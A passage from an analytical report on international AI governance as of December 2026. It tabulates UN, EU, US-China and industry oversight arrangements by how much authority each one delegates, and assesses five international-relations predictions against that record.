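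The Global Dialogue brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss policy, but its conclusions are not binding. The resolution scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The General Assembly has another meeting set for 15 December 2026, and no known decision has given the panel or the Dialogue stronger powers.

### What operates and what governments have only announced

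The table ranks these arrangements by how much authority states have delegated. From the third row down, states have delegated none, so those rows are ordered roughly by how much outsiders are allowed to see.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Authority delegated | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commission evaluations** | EU regulation | To examine models, require changes and impose fines | Powers in force; no completed evaluation known |
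| **UN scientific panel** | General Assembly resolution | To assess research and publish findings | Members appointed |
| **British tests of American models** | Voluntary agreements with developers | None | Access restored, with no public guarantee |
| **The Network** | Joint mission statement | None | Operating: joint tests and guidance |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | General Assembly resolution | None | A forum with annual meetings |
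| **US-China dialogue** | Understanding between the two leaders | None | One session by China's account; November session unconfirmed |
| **US-China incident channel** | Understanding between the two leaders | None | Announced; not known to be working |
| **Human control of military AI** | Spoken understanding | None | Announced by Bessent; no monitoring |

The spoken understanding on military AI is the least substantial of these. It does not appear in any written statement from the Shenzhen talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

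At home, the US government is leaving much of the checking to companies. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord, and the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). They also aim to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. If the auditors produce useful reports, an international body could later ask to see them, but the accord gives foreign governments no role.

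### How the five predictions have done

**The first prediction was that governments would accept shared test methods before inspection, and inspection before control over releases.** This fits well outside the EU. Governments there have shared test methods through the Network, and the United States and China have talked about doing the same, but no government has accepted compulsory international inspection. The Commission's powers are a partial exception, because it can have a model withdrawn even though evaluators still disagree about basic questions of scoring. But the prediction concerned the leading AI states, and the EU's members already had a legal union. It was also the easiest of the five predictions to get right, since governments nearly always try the less demanding steps first.

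Keohane's argument suggests that states without frontier developers will be enthusiastic and that the leading states will get special terms. The record is mixed. The vote on the UN panel fits this prediction, as does the absence of both leading states from the Finnish and Norwegian Call. But the United States joined the Network as a founding member on the same terms as Kenya, and hosted its first meeting. China backs the UN's role even though it has advanced developers of its own. It might be more accurate to say that the leading states join early when membership requires almost nothing of them, and that each prefers forums where its rival has less influence. This is compatible with Keohane's argument but doesn't match the prediction as neatly.

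One prediction is that international limits will come with monitoring wherever states are tempted to evade them. The main test would be an international cap on training, which no government has agreed to. The understanding on military decisions is weak evidence against the prediction, because it has no monitoring and the temptation to evade it is real. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons has no known monitoring either, but each government has its own reasons to keep control of its arsenal. Both promises may be too vague to count as the serious limits the prediction covers.

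Spillover would mean that a testing body takes on new tasks unless governments stop it at military models. There is little sign of this so far. The Network has moved from testing chatbots in several languages to testing agents, but it has gained no authority, and its new name describes a narrower purpose. The US-China dialogue grew out of trade talks, which looks a little like spillover, but alarm about Mythos explains its timing better than any need the talks created. Two years is also a short time to judge by, given how long ICAO took to start its audits. No commercial testing body has yet sought access to military models, which would be a more informative test.

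Nobody can yet test whether governments will delegate more as verification improves, because engineers have not offered them a reliable compute audit that protects other secrets. Some evidence favours Grieco. Lawder and Chiacu report Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Washington tightened chip controls in the same week as the talks. But Keohane also expects rivals to keep competing while they cooperate on something narrow. The British dispute doesn't settle the question either. Washington cut off an experienced evaluator in a friendly country, which better measurement would not have prevented, and then restored its access within weeks without any known improvement in the technology.
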